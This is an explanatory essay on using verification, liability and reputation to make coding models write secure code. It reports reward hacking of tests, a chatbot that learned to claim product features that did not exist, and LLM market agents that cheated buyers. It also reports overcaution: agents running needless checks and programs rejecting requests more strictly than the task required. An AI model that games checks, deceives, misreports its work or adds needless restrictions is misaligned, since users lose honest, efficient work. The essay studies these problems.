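Developers can strengthen their tests before training begins by looking for ways to cheat them. Rajan describes work in which one AI did this repeatedly and another repaired the tests, which cut Claude Opus 5's success at cheating from 69.9% to 12.1%. The repairs also need checking, because when Rajan had a model write new tests, 61.9% of them rejected the correct solution. Running each test on a known correct solution exposes this error, but developers need to have such a solution. Checking the agent's training solutions in this way cost only about $46 in model fees.

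A developer can also keep one checker out of training. If the coding model's scores rise on the checkers used in training but not on the one held out, the model has probably learnt to exploit weaknesses in the training checkers.

### Second opinions

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flaws and wrongly fails 10% of secure programs. Two such reviewers with independent errors would catch 96% of flaws if a program failed whenever either rejected it, but they would also fail 19% of secure programs. If 10% of programs are checked, adding the second reviewer lowers the necessary bonus only from 7.1 to 6.5. Having the second reviewer check a different 10% of programs instead would lower it to 3.6.

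A second reviewer is more useful when the first always misses a particular type of flaw, but only if the second can detect it. If the first reviewer never detects log injection, for example, every program with that flaw passes, while 10% of secure ones fail. The bonus then favours vulnerable code, and checking more programs with the same reviewer makes this worse.

A reviewer from the same family as the coding model may miss the same flaws, because both could have learnt from the same insecure examples. The models in Blain and Noiseux's study recognised most of the flaws in their own programs, so a related reviewer can still be useful, but a different reviewer would be most valuable for catching the flaws they missed.

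In Rajan's audit, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of the training solutions to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see those verdicts, agreed about 56 of them and rejected another 32. The estimated error rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must reject a solution and 10.5% if one rejection is enough. Both models come from Anthropic and no person checked their verdicts, so any errors they shared would not appear in these figures.

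### Needless precautions

Security checks can also encourage overtreatment, depending on what they reward. Quan and colleagues' method carries this risk because it rewards protective code wherever the teacher model recognises it. Attack tests carry less of this risk. If they reflect how people will use the program, the script that renames holiday photos should pass them with or without extra protective code. Both versions then earn the same bonus, and the simpler one still rates higher on visible quality.

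Farinha's experiment, which changed the prompt and involved no training, shows how strict security requirements can conflict with working code. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a list of security requirements, the share of its working programs that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21 out of 28, so the number that were both working and secure only rose from 17 to 18. With so few tasks, the higher share of secure programs could be due to chance.

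Six programs failed ordinary tests that the earlier versions had passed, and four of the programs were stricter than the task required. One rejected a request because it contained an unexpected field. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. SecureVibe and SecCoderX discourage such failures by giving their highest rewards only to secure code that also works or stays close to the original. But rejecting `pass1` is a reasonable precaution on a real website, and a model trained on this test would learn to accept weak passwords.

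## Liability: making someone pay for hidden defects

Liability makes whoever supplied the code pay after a flaw does harm. Unlike verification, it doesn't require anyone to find the flaw before the code is scored, which is a large part of why liability protected buyers in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment and verifiability did not. But someone has to notice the failure, trace it to the supplier and collect payment, and security flaws make each of these steps difficult.

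### Why a duty to pay can replace inspection

In the market model, undertreatment saves the expert 4 points and costs the buyer 10. The laboratory software ruled it out, but suppose instead that the expert can undertreat and owes the buyer 10 points if the failure comes to light, the buyer can trace it and the expert has the money. If all of this happens with probability q, undertreatment costs the expert 10q on average. It stops being profitable once

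10q > 4, or q > 40%

The buyer needs no knowledge of treatments. The expert knows which treatment is right and now has a reason to supply it.

In this calculation, liability can fail if the expert has too little to lose or would pay too late. An expert with only 3 points to lose will undertreat even if discovery is certain, because undertreating saves 4. An expert who discounts the future at 10% a year values a payment of 10 points due in ten years at 10 / 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 3.9 points today, slightly less than the saving.

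In the model, a failed treatment is obvious at once, but version A of the login function may run for years before anyone types `alice' --` into it. An attacker who gets in has good reason to leave no trace, and the owner may learn that customers' data have leaked without learning how. Years without a known break-in are therefore only weak evidence that the code is secure.

Tracing a flaw is harder when a person has also edited the code. A coding model might write a script that renames holiday photos and sensibly leave out checks on the files. A year later, someone connects the script to a web page where strangers can upload files. The project's history may show who wrote each line, but the vulnerability came from connecting the script to the page. Code that a programmer pasted from a chat window may carry no record of its origin.

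A large company that trains coding models can usually compensate a victim, but a person who sells an app built with one of those models may not be able to.

### Hindsight as a training signal

Liability in training doesn't require anyone to pay compensation. If code is later patched or reverted, or leads to a break-in, a developer could trace the problem to the response that contained the code and penalise that response.

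The closest experiment is in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to help customers choose among three products. The chatbot had access to each product's features, and the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary preference training, a judge compared two conversations as soon as the customers had made their decisions. In the hindsight version, the judge first learned how the purchases turned out, for example whether a television had the 8K resolution its buyer needed. A larger language model played the customers and judges and simulated the outcomes, so training didn't have to wait for real ones.

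The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to claim features that the products lacked. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. True utility in the table is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
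| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who rated the chatbots immediately could hardly tell them apart, although one gave much better advice. The method can work even if the simulated outcomes aren't perfectly accurate, because the chatbot's sales talk can't change them, so raising a customer's hopes earns no reward by itself.

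The result only partly carries over to security. Whether a television has 8K resolution is an experience quality, and the simulation could look it up in a table of product features. A model that simulates the future of a login function has to detect SQL injection vulnerabilities itself. If it can, it does the same job as an attack test or an AI reviewer and may miss the same flaws. If it can't, it will predict years of trouble-free use for both versions. Simulated hindsight seems better suited to harms that ordinary use reveals, such as code that is hard to change a year later.

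Real hindsight can reveal flaws that no reviewer anticipated. Paul and colleagues already used programmers' fixes to train their reward model, though they did not trace the fixes to the outputs of a model in training. Researchers have begun to follow the code that agents write after projects accept it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Xia and Miller studied 182 projects and found that agents' code lasted about as long as people's but needed more changes to fix defects. Kraishan found that projects changed code from some agents less often than human code. The two studies used different methods, including how long they followed each piece of code, so it isn't clear whether their findings conflict or only reflect different measurements. A developer who penalized a model for later changes to its code would have to make the same choices about method.

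A later change to the code is also ambiguous evidence of a defect. People rewrite sound code to add features, and they find more of the flaws in a busy project than in an abandoned one. Penalising every fix would therefore favour code that nobody looks at.

Delayed discovery is also a problem. Suppose each undiscovered flaw has the same chance of being found every month, and half are found within three years. Only 11% will be found in the first six months. If the developer can trace half of those to a response, about 5.5% of vulnerable responses will be penalized within six months. Each penalty would have to be about 9 to cancel a visible advantage of 0.5, as in the earlier security bonus example, and penalties that large bring back the problem of noisy scores.

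The model that wrote the flaw may be retired before anyone finds it. This matters less than it would if a mechanic had gone out of business, because the original request, the flawed code and the patched code can still form a training pair for the next model.

*The Verification Horizon* offers some guidance on how to use such late verdicts. Its Span-KTO method learns from users' replies by attaching each verdict to everything the agent did for one request and making disapproved work less likely. Deleting the disapproved work from the training data cut the average success rate on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, so rejected work evidently contains much that is worth learning. A verdict on a whole response would be imprecise when only one line out of 300 has a vulnerability, but a patch often shows which line was wrong.

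### Guarantees in contracts

A developer could also buy its ratings from a firm that guarantees them. Suppose a careful security check adds $20 to the cost of each comparison, one pair in five contains a flaw that hurried raters miss, and the developer has a specialist re-examine 2% of the pairs. A firm that skips the careful check gets caught on 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4% of pairs. Skipping the check saves the firm money unless it has to pay more than $5,000 for each missed flaw that the specialist finds.

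Such a firm would have reason to hire people who understand security, but also to call any doubtful program insecure, so the contract would also need a charge for false alarms. The guarantee works only if the specialist can recognise the flaws that the firm missed.

Many software companies avoid liability by limiting their warranties, as Kemper (2025) notes in *When the Vibes Are Off*. Sellers of AI agents can avoid it too. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

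Some of this caution is defensible, because a vendor that promised secure code without conditions would have to answer for edits it never saw and uses it never expected. A narrower promise would be easier to keep. For example, a vendor could guarantee that its code contains no SQL injection flaws as long as nobody has edited it, and keep a record of each response to settle disputes about edits. This would work for flaws that a test can demonstrate, but not for a missing permission check when the need for that check depends on the rest of the program.

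### Software under the EU's product liability rules

The law can impose liability that a seller would not accept voluntarily. The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defects in their products, including software and AI systems. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

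According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Each member state has to pass its own law to put the new rules into effect. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

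Several provisions of the Directive deal with the difficulties that hidden defects create:

- A security vulnerability can make a product defective, and the manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a criminal exploited it.
- A manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable if harm results from a missing security update.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how an AI system works.
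- A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This would hardly help with SQL injection.
- A contract cannot remove the victim's rights.

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. The table applies these limits to a case in which an attacker uses version A of the login function to get into Alice's account, assuming she can prove the defect and its effect.

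| What the attacker does | Can Alice claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, for the material loss |
| Turns off her heating through a connected thermostat, so that a pipe bursts | Yes, for the damage to her home |
| Deletes records that she uses for work | No |
| Publishes her private messages | Not for the loss of privacy itself, though data protection law may help |
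| Empties her bank account | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |

Many attackers want data or money, and the Directive mostly doesn't cover those harms or many losses to businesses. Kemper mentions a coding assistant that wiped a company's database. The company would have no claim under the Directive, though other laws or a contract might provide one.

Time limits also matter because a vulnerability can stay hidden for a long time. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. That limit extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but a long-hidden vulnerability does not extend it.

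### Who counts as the manufacturer

Januschewsky works in communications, builds software with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and planned to start testing an app with other users in mid-December 2026. Anyone who develops software and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer, whether or not an AI wrote the code. So does a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product. If an app like Januschewsky's harms a user, its maker is the obvious person to sue.

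It is much less clear whether the coding model's vendor would also be liable. The Directive treats an AI system as a product but excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and a coding model supplies source code. On one reading, the vendor has supplied only information, and the product is the app that runs the code. On another, a coding model that regularly writes vulnerable programs is itself a defective product, and it caused the harm to the app's users. Courts will probably have to decide between these readings.

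If both companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either one and leave them to divide the cost. The victim therefore does not have to work out whether the model or a later editor introduced the flaw. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, also counts as a manufacturer. That person can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part that the changes did not affect.

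### Reporting duties, and the gap left by a withdrawn law

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, regulates the security of software and connected devices before anyone suffers harm. Kemper lists its main requirements as secure design, risk assessments and security updates for at least five years. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) gives December 2027 as the final deadline for complying with the Act.

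One part of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the duty to report, already applies. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

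These duties should reveal more failures, but they do not apply to flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Tracing failures remains a problem even inside the companies concerned. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told The IT Nerd that many manufacturers lack an accurate list of the software in their products.

The Act could also make it easier to claim compensation. Under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the victim shows that it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. Where the Act's security requirements are meant to prevent that harm, showing that a product breaks them would be simpler than arguing about how safe a login page should be.

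The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted new rules that would also cover the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full rulebook, though parts of it are not yet in force.

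Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses a gap in the product liability rules, which exempt a manufacturer that has neither marketed a product nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses recent incidents with AI agents that raised the question of who should be responsible for harm during testing. For insecure code, the more pressing question is how to divide responsibility between the company that trains a coding model and the company that sells software built with it.

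When Kemper wrote in September 2025, the United States had no general law on product cybersecurity. It had sector-specific rules, contracts and general liability law, and Kemper judged that liability for software defects had worked less well than some people had hoped. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework would address attacks by models, which are a different problem from vulnerabilities in the software that models write.

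### From a claim to a reward

A legal duty changes a coding model only if it changes what the model's developer rewards. Suppose a model's habit of leaving out one check causes €1 million of harm a year. A quarter of this is harm that the law covers, victims notice and prove 40% of that, and the makers of the affected apps recover 20% of what they pay from the model's vendor. The vendor then pays

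€1,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 = €20,000

With these invented figures, a vendor considering only money would spend at most €20,000 a year to correct a habit that costs other people €1 million a year. Fines or higher damages could make up for the missing claims, much as a larger bonus makes up for checking fewer programs.

The app makers might put pressure on the vendor too. Once they have to pay for vulnerable code, they have reason to choose a model that writes less of it, if they can tell which one that is. They can't correct this flaw in the model, but its developer can correct it for every user at once. This supports the view in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) that individual users should not be solely responsible for making AI-written code secure.

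A vendor facing large claims could limit its liability to business customers, scan the model's output before users see it, or retrain the model. The law may also lead companies to produce paperwork instead of improving security. Kemper warns that they could have a coding agent write their risk assessments and technical documentation, which would look plausible but describe work that nobody had done. Research on expert markets calls charging for such work overcharging.

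If the vendor chooses retraining, its engineers need correctly labeled examples of vulnerable code. Unlike the expert in the market model, the vendor may not know which programs need correcting, and a court case identifies one flaw, perhaps years late. Liability therefore mainly gives the vendor a reason to pay for verification, which is still necessary. But once a flaw is proven, engineers can search for the same pattern in the model's other output and build training examples from what they find.

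### Needless precautions

A seller who pays for missing precautions but not for needless ones has a reason to add too many. In the market model, the expert had to cover the extra cost of an unnecessary treatment, which discouraged overtreatment. With a coding model, much of the burden falls on users, who wait longer and have more code to maintain. A vendor that charges by usage may even earn more from needless precautions.

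Coding agents do unnecessary work even without liability. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 48 programming tasks and counted runs with more defensive work than the task required, such as repeating a test that had already passed. Depending on the model, this happened in 64% to 98% of runs when the instructions did not state how much checking to do, and in 3% to 21% when they did. Runs with needless checks took about 1.5 times as long as runs without them and succeeded about as often.

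Luo and colleagues attribute this to "silent forks", points where an agent will succeed whether it stops or runs another test. A reward for success is the same on both branches, so training on it doesn't favour either choice. A penalty for missing precautions would push agents towards more checking at these points, though this is an inference. However, the extra work in the experiment was mostly repeated tests, which don't change the program.

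Training can target both needless and missing checks. Luo and colleagues first rewarded a small model only when a whole run succeeded without either error, but its behaviour did not improve. They then trained it on pairs of next steps taken from the same point in a run. Some pairs favoured stopping over another needless test, and others favoured a required test over stopping too early. The share of runs with too much or too little checking fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, a modest gain that required a program that could tell required checks from needless ones.

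### Insurance and small developers

Insurance helps victims because it provides money to pay them, but it can weaken the vendor's reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs a vendor 20 and lowers its expected compensation payments from 100 to 60. Without insurance, the precaution is worth buying. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the vendor would spend 20 and save nothing. If the insurer can assess the vendor's security well enough to pass on three-quarters of the 40 saved, the premium falls by 30 and the precaution is worth buying again. An insurer with claims from many companies may know better than any one of them which flaws lead to expensive harm, but somebody still has to measure hidden quality to set the premium.

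Small developers are the hardest case. Someone in Januschewsky's position can quickly build an app with a coding agent but may have neither the skill to review it nor the money to compensate users. Strict liability could keep such apps off the market, including some safe ones. The usual reply is that users suffer the same harm whatever the developer's size, and that AI review costs a few dollars per change, so basic checks are now affordable even for a small app.

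Under the Directive, a small company that supplies a software component can agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer won't reclaim from it any compensation paid to a victim. The victim can still sue either company.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free login library is therefore not liable for flaws in it. A company that builds the library into a product it sells is liable for the harm those flaws cause and has no claim against the volunteer under the Directive, so it has good reason to check the code first.

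## Reputation, ratings and disclosed objectives

Fear of losing customers can keep a seller honest even when nobody can sue, but only if buyers eventually learn how the seller treated them. When defects are hidden, buyers often don't find out, and a seller's wish to look honest can even make the service worse.

### The value of future trade

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest without any courts. They assume that buyers learn a product's quality by using it and tell one another at no cost, so a seller can cheat only once. An honest seller earns a profit H in every period. A cheat earns a larger profit C for one period and nothing afterwards. If the interest rate per period is r, honesty pays when

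H / r > C / (1 + r)

The left side is the present value of all future honest profits, and the right side is the present value of cheating once.

In the market model, the expensive treatment costs the seller 6 points and the cheap one costs 2. If every buyer needs the expensive one and the price is 6, an honest seller makes no profit and so has no future profit to lose, which means cheating pays even though every buyer will hear about it. With an interest rate of 5%, honesty starts to pay at a price of 6.20, where the present value of earning 0.20 every period (0.20 / 0.05) and that of earning 4.20 once by cheating (4.20 / 1.05) are both 4. Klein and Leffler's main result is that buyers have to pay a premium above cost to give the seller a reason to stay honest.

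They assume that the quality is an experience quality. For a credence quality, suppose instead that buyers discover cheating in any period with probability q. A seller who cheats then earns the higher profit until caught, so the premium has to exceed 4r / q.

| Chance per period that buyers discover the cheating | Premium needed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 6.20 |
| 10% | 2 | 8 |
| 5% | 4 | 10 |
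| 1% | 20 | 26 |

Once the chance of discovery falls to 5%, an honest seller costs the buyer 10 points, which is all that a solved problem is worth to them.

A widely used coding model writes so many programs that someone will certainly find some of its flaws. But every model writes some vulnerable code, so a single flaw is weak evidence about the developer. To judge a developer, buyers would have to compare how often different models write flawed code, and few buyers can.

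Buyers also learn about security mostly from bad news, because they don't see the break-ins that good security prevents. In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009) show that when buyers learn through bad news, a firm's incentive to invest in quality grows with its reputation, so firms with poor reputations have the least reason to invest. When buyers learn through good news, the incentive shrinks as reputation grows. Published security tests could supply good news, which would give a developer with a poor record more reason to improve.

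Customers may also reward the wrong thing. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* finds that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Drivers want to pass, and a dirty exhaust mostly harms other people. Similarly, a coding agent that reports problems with its own work could lose users to one that reports success.

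### An honest mechanic with a reputation to protect

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which an honest expert's concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. A mechanic sees whether each car needs a new engine or a tune-up, which are equally likely. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic did but not which repairs the cars needed. They also know that some mechanics are bad and replace every engine.

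Suppose the right repair gains the customer 1 point, the wrong one loses 2, and a good mechanic shares the customer's gains and losses. Customers will come as long as the chance that the mechanic is bad stays below two-thirds. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. If one mechanic in ten is bad to begin with, the chance is 64% after four replacements in a row and 78% after five, so the fifth would end the business.

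A good mechanic who has just replaced four engines therefore has a reason to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine. The mechanic loses 3 points now but proves that they aren't bad, since a bad mechanic never does a tune-up. Customers anticipate this and expect a tune-up whatever their car needs, which is worth −0.5 points to them on average, so they stay away after the fourth replacement. The mechanic then has a reason to avoid the fourth replacement, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier one, back to the first customer. As the mechanic becomes more patient, the value of the business falls towards zero.

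*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the conditions under which this happens. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the expert could do to attract them must risk looking like the work of a bad expert. The problem persists even if customers learn whether the repairs worked, unless that information is perfectly accurate. It can disappear if enough experts are known to be committed to honesty. Ely and Välimäki show that it can also disappear when customers have long-run interests of their own, as in the case of a company that uses the same coding model for years.

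A coding model's developer could face a similar temptation. Suppose users dislike models that add needless checks to every program, but can't tell which checks are needed. Then even a necessary check makes a model look like the ones they dislike. The developer might respond by training the model to write leaner code that leaves out some necessary checks. This is only an analogy, and nobody seems to have tested it on coding models.

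Experiments with people give the theory mixed support. *Doing Bad to Look Good*, by Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, found that people did not behave badly just to improve their image, but some did when a good image would raise their later earnings. An earlier experiment by Grosskopf and Sarin found that reputation did almost no harm and helped less than theory predicts, according to *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023).

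### Online ratings of repair shops

Kerschbamer and colleagues ran a field experiment to test whether customers can protect themselves by looking up the problem online or reading other customers' reviews. They bought 12 identical laptops and slightly loosened the memory modules, so that the machines beeped and would not start. A repair shop only has to push the modules back in. A customer who looks up the beeps online learns that the likely cause is the memory or, if not that, the main circuit board.

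The researchers emailed 119 German shops before an undercover customer dropped off a laptop. The emails differed only in what they added to the request.

| Added to the email | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38.21 |
| A guess that the memory was at fault (correct) | €44.85 |
| A request to call if the repair would cost more than €50 | €47.09 |
| A guess that the circuit board was at fault (wrong) | €84.50 |
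| A request to call if the repair would cost more than €200 | €86.86 |

One €450 bill inflates the average price after a wrong guess, which is €67.10 without that bill. Wrong guesses raised the price considerably, and correct ones did not lower it. Customers can't tell whether their guess is right, so in this market they were better off not offering one.

Ratings were more useful. In a second round, the researchers took laptops with the same fault to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops rated above the median charged an average of €43.48, and those rated below it charged €59.52. All 58 shops fixed the computer, so the ratings predicted only the price of the repair. The experiment doesn't show that ratings made any shop more honest, because the researchers did not change the ratings.

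The ratings predicted something about prices, which is surprising because reviewers couldn't judge whether a bill was fair. Kerschbamer and colleagues had two assistants code about 3,000 reviews and found that unfriendliness and failed repairs lowered a shop's rating most. Shops that treated customers well in visible ways apparently also charged them more fairly. This resembles the covariance rule for training, where rewarding visible quality improves hidden quality if the two are positively correlated.

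Fake reviews can break this link. The review site Yelp separates the reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable. Shops with more positive recommended reviews charged less, but shops with more positive reviews in the less reliable group charged more.

### Public rankings of coding models

A public ranking is the closest thing coding models have to a shop's star rating. BigCodeArena bases its ranking on visitors' votes between two anonymous programs. Zhuo and colleagues ranked ten models from early 2025 by fitting the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest. The order stayed much the same when Zhuo and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of the votes, and to comparisons within the same programming language or the same kind of running environment.

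These checks show that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on chance or on which tasks each model got. They can't reveal a flaw that visitors overlooked, because every resample contains the same oversight.

Endor Labs' leaderboard, by contrast, scores models with the security tests in its extended version of SusVibes, so a model gets no credit for code that only looks secure. But the tests cover only flaws that people have already found and fixed, and a developer that trained on similar tasks could improve its model's rank without making the model's code much safer on other tasks.

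A ranking by visible quality would still be a fair guide to security if the two went together, as friendliness and fair prices did in Berlin. Endor Labs' scores suggest that they only sometimes do. Among the three combinations of model and agent software it reported in early 2026, the order for working code was the reverse of the order for code that was both working and secure, so someone who chose the best for working code would have got the least secure. Among the five from September, the two orders were identical. These samples are small, and a program counts as secure only if it also works, which makes the two orders more likely to match.

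A third kind of ranking could use disclosed incidents, which would include flaws that no test anticipated. But a popular model will have more incidents simply because people use it more. Thirty incidents in 10 million programs is a better record than ten in 1 million. The ranking would also penalise developers that investigate and report their failures, unless every developer had to report.

### Scoring the raters

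Raters also have reputations. A company that pays people to compare programs has to decide which raters to keep, and a cheap way to do this is to measure how often each rater agrees with the others.

Suppose 80 of 100 pairs have no hidden flaw, and every rater agrees with the majority on 90% of them. In the other 20 pairs, one program has a vulnerability but looks better, so the majority prefers it. A typical rater agrees with the majority on 90% of these pairs too. A careful rater notices every flaw and always chooses the secure program.

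| Way of scoring | Typical rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority on all 100 pairs | 90% | 72% |
| Correct answers on the 20 pairs with a flaw | 10% | 100% |

If the company drops every rater below 80% agreement, it loses the only one who was catching the flaws. A careful rater who knows the rule is in the same position as Ely and Välimäki's mechanic, because an honest judgement looks like poor work. The rater can keep the job by voting for the program that others will probably prefer.

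Scoring raters on cases with known answers avoids this. The company could plant flaws in sound programs, as OpenAI's contractors did to train CriticGPT, and mix the results into the ordinary work. It should also include sound programs, or a rater could get full marks by calling everything insecure. The method's main weakness is that it rewards attention only to the kinds of flaws the company thought to plant. Raters who learn to recognise the test cases may also make an effort only on those.

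### Markets run by language models

Two studies put language models in the expert market. Both used four experts and four buyers, with the costs and payoffs of the laboratory experiment. Depending on the condition, the experts were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the total payoff of expert and buyer, or they were given no such instruction. In Erlei's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role in 480 markets that each lasted one round. No buyer approached an expert in the markets without liability, while every buyer did in the markets with it.

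The experts' prices were mostly too high for a buyer who expected to be cheated. But under verifiability, buyers also refused to trade when experts who had been told to maximise the total payoff posted equal markups and would have treated them honestly. The buyers could not see the experts' instructions and assumed they would be cheated. When people played the same one-round game with each other, 66% of buyers traded even with no rule, and most experts treated them honestly.

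Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the one-round game with GPT-5.1. With no rule, nearly all buyers traded when experts who had been told to maximise the total payoff posted low prices of 2 and 6. Under verifiability, buyers also accepted the low prices of experts with no stated objective, who then cheated them. The complete lack of trade in Erlei's markets is therefore not a general feature of markets run by language models.

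Erlei and Meub then let the same groups trade for 16 rounds, in 15 markets for each combination of conditions. With reputation, buyers could recognise experts they had dealt with before but saw no ratings from other buyers, so the study tests private experience and not public reputation. The table shows the share of buyers with the big problem who got the cheap treatment. The first row comes from the versions with competition in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

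| Experts | No rule, no reputation | No rule, reputation | Verifiability, no reputation | Verifiability, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Changing the instruction cut undertreatment from nearly 100% to nearly zero, while reputation never changed it by more than 13 percentage points and sometimes increased it. However, experts given the fairness instruction overtreated 25% to 39% of buyers with the small problem. Experts told to maximise the total payoff lost money when there was no rule, so a real business could not keep operating this way.

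Reputation did little, partly because buyers chose by price and ignored the experts' incentives. In a typical round, most buyers who traded went to the same expert. With no rule and self-interested experts, buyers paid about 4 points on average. Most kept buying even though a buyer who always gets the cheap treatment can expect to gain only about 1 point at that price, less than the 1.6 points from staying out.

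Erlei and Meub also report large effects of reputation on efficiency, but these are hard to trust. With no rule, reputation lowered efficiency from 50% to 19% among self-interested experts and raised it from 47% to 78% among those with no stated objective. When experts undertreat everyone, a trade adds 8 points to total income if the buyer's problem is small and subtracts 2 if it is big. The reported incomes imply that about 69% of the self-interested experts' customers had small problems in the markets without reputation, but about 47% did in the markets with it. Buyers did not know which problem they had, so reputation can't have caused this difference. The difference accounts for the whole fall in efficiency. Among experts with no stated objective, a smaller difference in the opposite direction accounts for more than half of the rise.

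### Showing buyers the objective

If the experts' instructions matter so much, buyers should benefit from seeing them. Erlei tested this with people as buyers. Human experts could hand their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in some markets always maximised the expert's payoff and in others followed an instruction the expert chose. The 610 buyers saw which experts had delegated, and half also saw the AI's instruction. The table shows the results with no rule. Efficiency is total income as a share of the maximum, a more generous measure than the one in the laboratory experiment.

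| AI's objective | Shown to buyers | Efficiency | Buyer's average income | Expert's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's payoff | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's payoff | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When buyers could not see the objective, the self-interested AI attracted them with low prices of 3 and 5. It always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5, so a buyer could expect to gain nothing. The AI that maximised the total payoff posted prices of 4 and 8 but treated buyers honestly, so they could expect to gain 4 points on average. Disclosing the objectives cut the share of buyers who chose a self-interested AI from 53% to 11% and raised the share who chose one that maximised the total payoff from 20% to 58%. With liability, disclosure still attracted more buyers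 when experts chose the objective (87% versus 76%), but it made no significant difference to efficiency or incomes.

The buyers could rely on what they saw because the experimenter controlled it. In a real market, a self-interested seller would have an incentive to claim a better objective, and Erlei warns that buyers would probably dismiss such claims unless a regulator enforced them. Competition may also be necessary for buyers to benefit. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023), Hu and Lei model a single expert who sets the prices. They find that forcing the expert to report truthfully more often generally doesn't benefit the client, because the expert can charge for the better information.

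### Instructions and training

Each of these objectives was a sentence in a prompt, so the results show that the models could consistently follow such an instruction, but not what preference training had taught them to do without one. The markets with no stated objective are better evidence of that, and both models usually cheated in them. Even there, though, the prompt cast the model as a participant looking for a strategy, called the two sides Player A and Player B, and included a statement that there was no legal obligation to solve the other player's problem. A model may treat this as a game to win but behave differently with a real customer. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards.

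An instruction would probably have less effect on code, because a coding model may not know the right solution, whereas these experts knew the right treatment. General instructions to write secure code have so far removed only a small share of vulnerabilities.

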